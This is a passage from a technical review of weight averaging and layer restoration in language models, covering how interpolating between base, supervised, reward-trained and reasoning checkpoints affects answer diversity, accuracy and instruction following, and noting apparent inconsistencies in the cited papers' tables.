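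Averaging the weights recovered some of these abilities but reduced reward somewhat. The trade-off was usually better than with the other methods, which included stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier version. Averaging also did better than three strengths of KL penalty in a separate test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Replaying pre-training text during reward training did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as reward-training data.

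Lin and colleagues recommend a mixing proportion of α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting reward. Their formula defines α as the reward-trained model's share, so a model could move four-fifths of the way back to the supervised checkpoint without losing reward, which seems implausible. The advice makes more sense if α is the supervised checkpoint's share, so the 0.2 is poor evidence that reward stays flat over much of the way back.

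In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) study the same stage of training in Gemma 7B. They run reinforcement learning several times from one supervised model, merge the results with SLERP, and then average the merged model with the supervised one in varying proportions. At a given KL divergence from the supervised model, the averaged models get more reward than snapshots from an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

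An advantage of this kind is expected in theory. If training reaches its optimum and averaging weights is equivalent to averaging logits, every model on the path has the highest reward possible for its divergence, so a snapshot with the same divergence could match that reward but not exceed it. However, Ramé and colleagues' KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the model's own recent weights instead of from the fixed supervised model. The improvement over ordinary snapshots therefore reflects this change in training and the merging of several runs, as well as moving the weights back toward their starting point.

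Lin and colleagues don't measure diversity along their path. Ramé and colleagues confirm that optimising for reward can make a model's answers less diverse, but they mainly compare reward with KL divergence, which measures diversity only indirectly. A low divergence means that the model's answers resemble the supervised model's, which may already be repetitive.

### Averaging within supervised fine-tuning

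*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* covers an earlier stretch of training. Its main experiments fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased maths questions for ten epochs (passes through the data). The path runs from the checkpoint after the first epoch to a later one, so it omits the step from the base model to the first checkpoint, when the model presumably learns most of the answer format.

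During ordinary fine-tuning, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-2B and measured the shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how much the solutions' embeddings differed. All three measures fell as training went on, as the model settled on a single line of reasoning for each problem as well as a single answer.

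They then averaged the weights of the first and last checkpoints, giving one checkpoint a share of 0.1 to 0.9 and the other the rest. Some of the averaged models beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the first on pass@k. An even split generally worked well, so they used it for the other tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7% higher than the last checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many samples. The paper reports its three diversity measures only for checkpoints that weren't averaged, so the evidence that averaging restores variety comes from pass@k.

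A simple inequality connects pass@k to variety. Let ρ be a model's chance of solving a given problem in one try. Then, for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2).

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first solves each problem half the time, so its solve rate has zero variance across problems and the upper bound on its pass@2 is 0.75. The second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so the variance is 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.5. The bound is exact for k = 2 but can be very loose at larger k. For the second model, the bound on pass@10 is 0.97, while the true value is still 0.5.

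Fine-tuning lowered the average failure rate on GSM8K but raised its variance across problems, because the model came to solve some problems nearly always and others almost never. Averaging the weights lowered both the average failure rate and the variance. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the variance but made the average solution worse.

Even so, ordinary sampling wastes many tries on repeated answers. With the best checkpoint and settings, two samples from Qwen-2.5-0.5B included a correct answer 57% of the time. Trying its two most probable distinct answers would have succeeded 76% of the time.

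The averaged models were also better starting points for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint. The result holds in a weaker form for a model that had already been through general post-training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained for five more epochs on 114,000 reasoning examples, and averaging its checkpoints from epochs 3 and 5 improved pass@1 and pass@k on a maths competition with only 30 problems.

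### How the starting point limits recovery

A theoretical result in the same paper limits what averaging back to a later checkpoint can restore. It assumes the model chooses one answer from several equally good ones and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning ends with all the probability on one good answer, and which one depends on chance. With a KL penalty, if training converges, the good answers keep the probabilities they had relative to one another at the start.

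Suppose the supervised model gives three good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and a bad answer 0.2. Ideal training with a light penalty raises the good answers to about 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, which keeps their ratio at 5:2:1. Averaging the trained model's logits with the supervised model's also keeps this ratio, whatever the mixing proportion, so moving back would only return probability to the bad answer and would not add variety among the good ones.

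Real training rarely matches this idealized case, and the rejection sampling that Lin and colleagues used has no KL penalty, so averaging could restore variety there. But we can't expect averaging to restore variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed, and in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning accounted for all of the lost embedding distance.

### Choosing layers with random characters

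*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (February 2026) describes selective layer restoration, which still uses the base model as the source of variety but restores only one block of consecutive layers to the base weights and leaves the chat weights in the rest of the network. The paper reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

They chose the block with a task whose answer is a single character. A prompt might ask for a random integer from 0 to 5 and nothing else. There are 20 such prompts for digits and 20 for letters. The score uses only the model's probabilities for the next token:

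validity = Σ P(v), summed over the allowed characters v

diversity = −Σ q(v) log q(v), where q(v) = P(v) / validity.

Diversity ignores the probability on forbidden tokens because it is calculated from rescaled probabilities. If a chat model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.90 and each of the other five allowed digits 0.02, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 0.49. If a base model gives each of the six digits a probability of 0.12, its validity is 0.72 and its diversity is 1.79, the maximum for six options.

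Testing every block this way took 30 to 60 minutes per model on one GPU. As the researchers restored more layers from a fixed starting layer, diversity rose steadily and validity fell gradually. The blocks that gave the most diversity at each level of validity formed a smooth curve. None of the three chat models lay on this curve, so each had a restored version that was at least as good on one measure and better on the other.

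For each model, the researchers picked the block of layers that gave the most diverse output while keeping at least 90% of the chat model's validity. Counting from zero, these were layers 12 to 17 of 32 in Llama, 17 to 27 of 42 in Gemma, and 12 to 27 of 28 in Qwen.

### Results on writing, questions and maths

All versions received the model's default chat template and the same sampling settings, which removes the main doubt about Hu and colleagues' sweep.

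On jokes, poems and stories, restoring layers raised diversity, measured by embedding distance, by 42.5% on average and lowered a judge model's quality scores by 2.1%. For comparison, the researchers averaged the whole chat model with its base model, using a proportion they had also tuned on the random-character task. They report that this raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%, but the paper's table gives 24.0% and 7.0%. One entry in the table appears to be a copying error, and Qwen's diversity scores for stories are identical to those for poems. The averages are therefore approximate, but restoring layers ranks ahead of averaging the models despite these problems.

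Questions with many short correct answers, such as naming a US national park, give a cleaner comparison. Each model answered each of 40 such questions 128 times. Precision is the share of answers that were correct, and entropy measures the variety among the correct ones. The table includes two controls that restore the same number of layers at the start or end of the network.

| Version | Llama precision | Llama entropy | Gemma precision | Gemma entropy | Qwen precision | Qwen entropy |
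|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.986 | 1.44 | 0.994 | 0.77 | 0.999 | 0.66 |
| Chat model, temperature 1.5 | 0.982 | 1.95 | 0.990 | 1.26 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| Whole-model average | 0.981 | 1.76 | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.977 | 0.92 |
| Chosen layers restored | 0.968 | 2.32 | 0.978 | 1.83 | 0.978 | 1.58 |
| First layers restored | 0.970 | 1.41 | 0.992 | 0.79 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| Last layers restored | 0.901 | 1.77 | 0.951 | 1.57 | 0.695 | 1.51 |

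An entropy of 1.44 corresponds to about four equally likely answers, and 2.32 to about ten. Restoring the chosen layers made Llama's answers much more varied and lowered precision by less than two percentage points. It also worked better than raising the chat model's temperature to 1.5.

In all three models, raising the sampling temperature gave more variety than averaging the whole model's weights. Precision at the higher temperature was slightly higher than with averaging in two models and 0.3 points lower in Gemma. Anyone who wants more varied short answers could therefore raise the temperature instead of using the averaged weights tested here.

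These gains might be different under ordinary sampling. The experiments used min-p sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. A small change in the weights could therefore make an answer appear for the first time, for example by raising a token from 8% to 12% of the top token's probability.

The choice of questions inflates the maths results. The researchers kept only GSM8K questions that the chat model had failed with greedy decoding. On these, restoring layers raised Gemma's pass@1 from 1.1% to 21.2% and its pass@64 from 26.3% to 84.2%. A different model with the same overall accuracy as the chat model would fail partly different questions, so it would also score much better on this set. Whole-model averaging, which reached 8.3% and 44.2%, is a fairer comparison, but a model whose behaviour has changed more still benefits more from the selection.

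### How far back the averaged models were

The paper's whole-model averages use α = 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. In its formula, α is the base model's share, so λ would be 0.15, 0.50 and 0.10. Llama and Gemma would then still follow the constraint to answer with one allowed character when their weights are close to the base model's.

The results suggest that the label is reversed. At the midpoint, Qwen loses 20% of its judged quality on poems and 15% on stories. Llama and Gemma lose at most 6% on any writing task, though by the formula they are much closer to their base models. Under that formula, Gemma would be nine-tenths base model and still answer 99.3% of the open-ended questions correctly. In Hu and colleagues' sweep, by contrast, newer Gemma models had lost at least 96% of their advantage on IFEval at λ = 0.1.

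If α is instead the chat model's share, the values of λ are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.90, and the pattern makes sense. Llama and Gemma change little because they have barely moved toward the base model, while Qwen changes a lot. Only Qwen would then show that a simple constraint survives to the midpoint. For the other two, the tuning stopped within the first two tenths of the path, presumably because validity dropped too much past that point.

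This also affects the comparison with layer restoration. The paper tests one averaged model per family, and for Llama and Gemma that model probably moves only a little toward the base model. Testing more values of λ on the same questions might produce averaged models with much more variety, and would show how much precision they lose. The published results compare one chosen setting of each method, so they don't establish that restoring layers is better at every level of variety.

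### What different layers contribute

Restoring the first layers hardly changed the variety of answers in any of the three models. Restoring the last layers increased variety but also produced more wrong answers. In Llama and Gemma, the best block to restore was between the first and last layers.

The Qwen control can't be right as described. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the chosen block, layers 12 to 27, is the last 16. The control also restores the last 16 layers and should produce the same model, but its precision is 0.695, while the chosen block's is 0.978. Either the paper misstates the block or something went wrong in one of the runs. The evidence that middle layers are special therefore comes from two models.

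Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of a reward-trained OpenLLaMA model into three parts and averaged the weights of one part at a time with those of the supervised checkpoint. Averaging the first part improved both the reward and the abilities the model had before reward training. Averaging the other parts gave different trade-offs between the two. The pattern also held for models trained with other algorithms.

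They explain this with a simplified classifier in which two models each rely on n features, n_o of them shared. If the models do similar tasks, averaging them multiplies the strength of the evidence for the right answer by √(2n/(n + n_o)). This factor falls from about 1.41 when no features are shared to 1 when all of them are. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no gain. On this account, both models' early layers are useful because they do work that any language task needs, such as representing words. This is more an intuition than a derivation, because the classifier has one layer and a transformer has dozens.

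The two findings are reasonably consistent. Moving early layers back seems to do little harm, but it doesn't increase variety either. Averaging the whole model changes these layers too, but it changes the late layers more, where restoring the base weights reduces correct answers the most. Lin and colleagues take advantage of such differences by giving each part of the model its own averaging proportion. On Zephyr-7B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. The gain in win rate is about the size of the sampling error, but there is no sign of a loss.

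### A path between two post-trained models

Interpolating between two models that both follow instructions well can also produce a model that does not. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged two released versions of Qwen3-4B in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version first writes out long reasoning and closes it with a special marker. The table shows how often this marker appeared on AIME'25, a set of 30 competition problems, and the average accuracy there and on IFEval.

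| Thinking model's share | AIME accuracy | AIME pass@64 | Marker present | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 76.7% | 0% | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 86.7% | 0% | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 1,556 |
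| 1 | 80.4% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 86.6% | 2,091 |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Up to a share of 0.4, answers grow longer without the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from almost never appearing to always appearing. Above 0.6, the model mostly writes more on the maths problems. A larger Qwen3 model goes through the same stages, but the marker becomes standard between 0.5 and 0.8.

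The reasoning may change less abruptly than the marker does. In one example at a share of 0.4, the model reasons at length, much as the Thinking model does, but ends its reasoning with a marker meant for calling a tool, so the answer is counted as having no explicit reasoning. The wrong marker may also explain why IFEval falls by 15 points and then recovers. If the software can't find the end of the reasoning, it probably treats all of it as part of the answer, which would break many of the instructions. Wu and colleagues attribute the dip to instructions that limit length, which the overlong answers would also violate.

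A single token can cause a sharp drop in a benchmark score even while the model's other behaviour changes gradually. An end-of-reply token could have the same effect as the weights move from base to chat.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the Instruct model with Qwen3-4B's base model at a Thinking share of 0.8, which is λ = 0.8 on the path from the base model to the Thinking model. The merged model scored 85.0% on IFEval, 1.6 points below the Thinking model. If the base model scores below 50%, the merged model lost less than 5% of the Thinking model's gain over the base, far less than the 32% to 78% that Hu and colleagues' results give for Qwen2.5 at the same λ. AIME accuracy fell much more, from 80.4% to 67.7%, probably because small errors add up over the long solutions these problems need. Pass@64 was slightly higher, at 93.3% instead of 90.0%, a difference of one problem.

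The reasoning habit is also spread unevenly across the network. Averaging only the last two-thirds of the layers at a share of 0.8 produced the marker in every answer, while averaging only the first two-thirds produced it in 48% of answers. Leaving the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, out of the average almost eliminated the marker. Leaving out the attention parts, which combine information across tokens, kept the marker but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%. In this model, the form of an answer and its correctness depend on partly different weights.

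### Can variety and instruction following be separated?

For short answers, variety and accuracy can be separated to a considerable degree, because they don't depend on the same weights in the same way. In Llama, restoring six middle layers gives more variety and fewer wrong answers than restoring the last six. Uniform averaging changes all layers in the same proportion, so the trade-offs that Hu and colleagues measured are probably not the best available from the same two sets of weights.

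The evidence is weaker for demanding instructions. Naming a national park and giving a random digit are easy requests, and *Not All Layers Need Tuning* doesn't include IFEval or any other test that puts several constraints on a long answer. The restored models lost quality mostly on the longer writing tasks, poems and stories. The three models also all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

None of these experiments measures calibration either. Measuring it on MMLU-Pro after restoring each block would show whether the layers that narrow a chat model's answers also make it overconfident.
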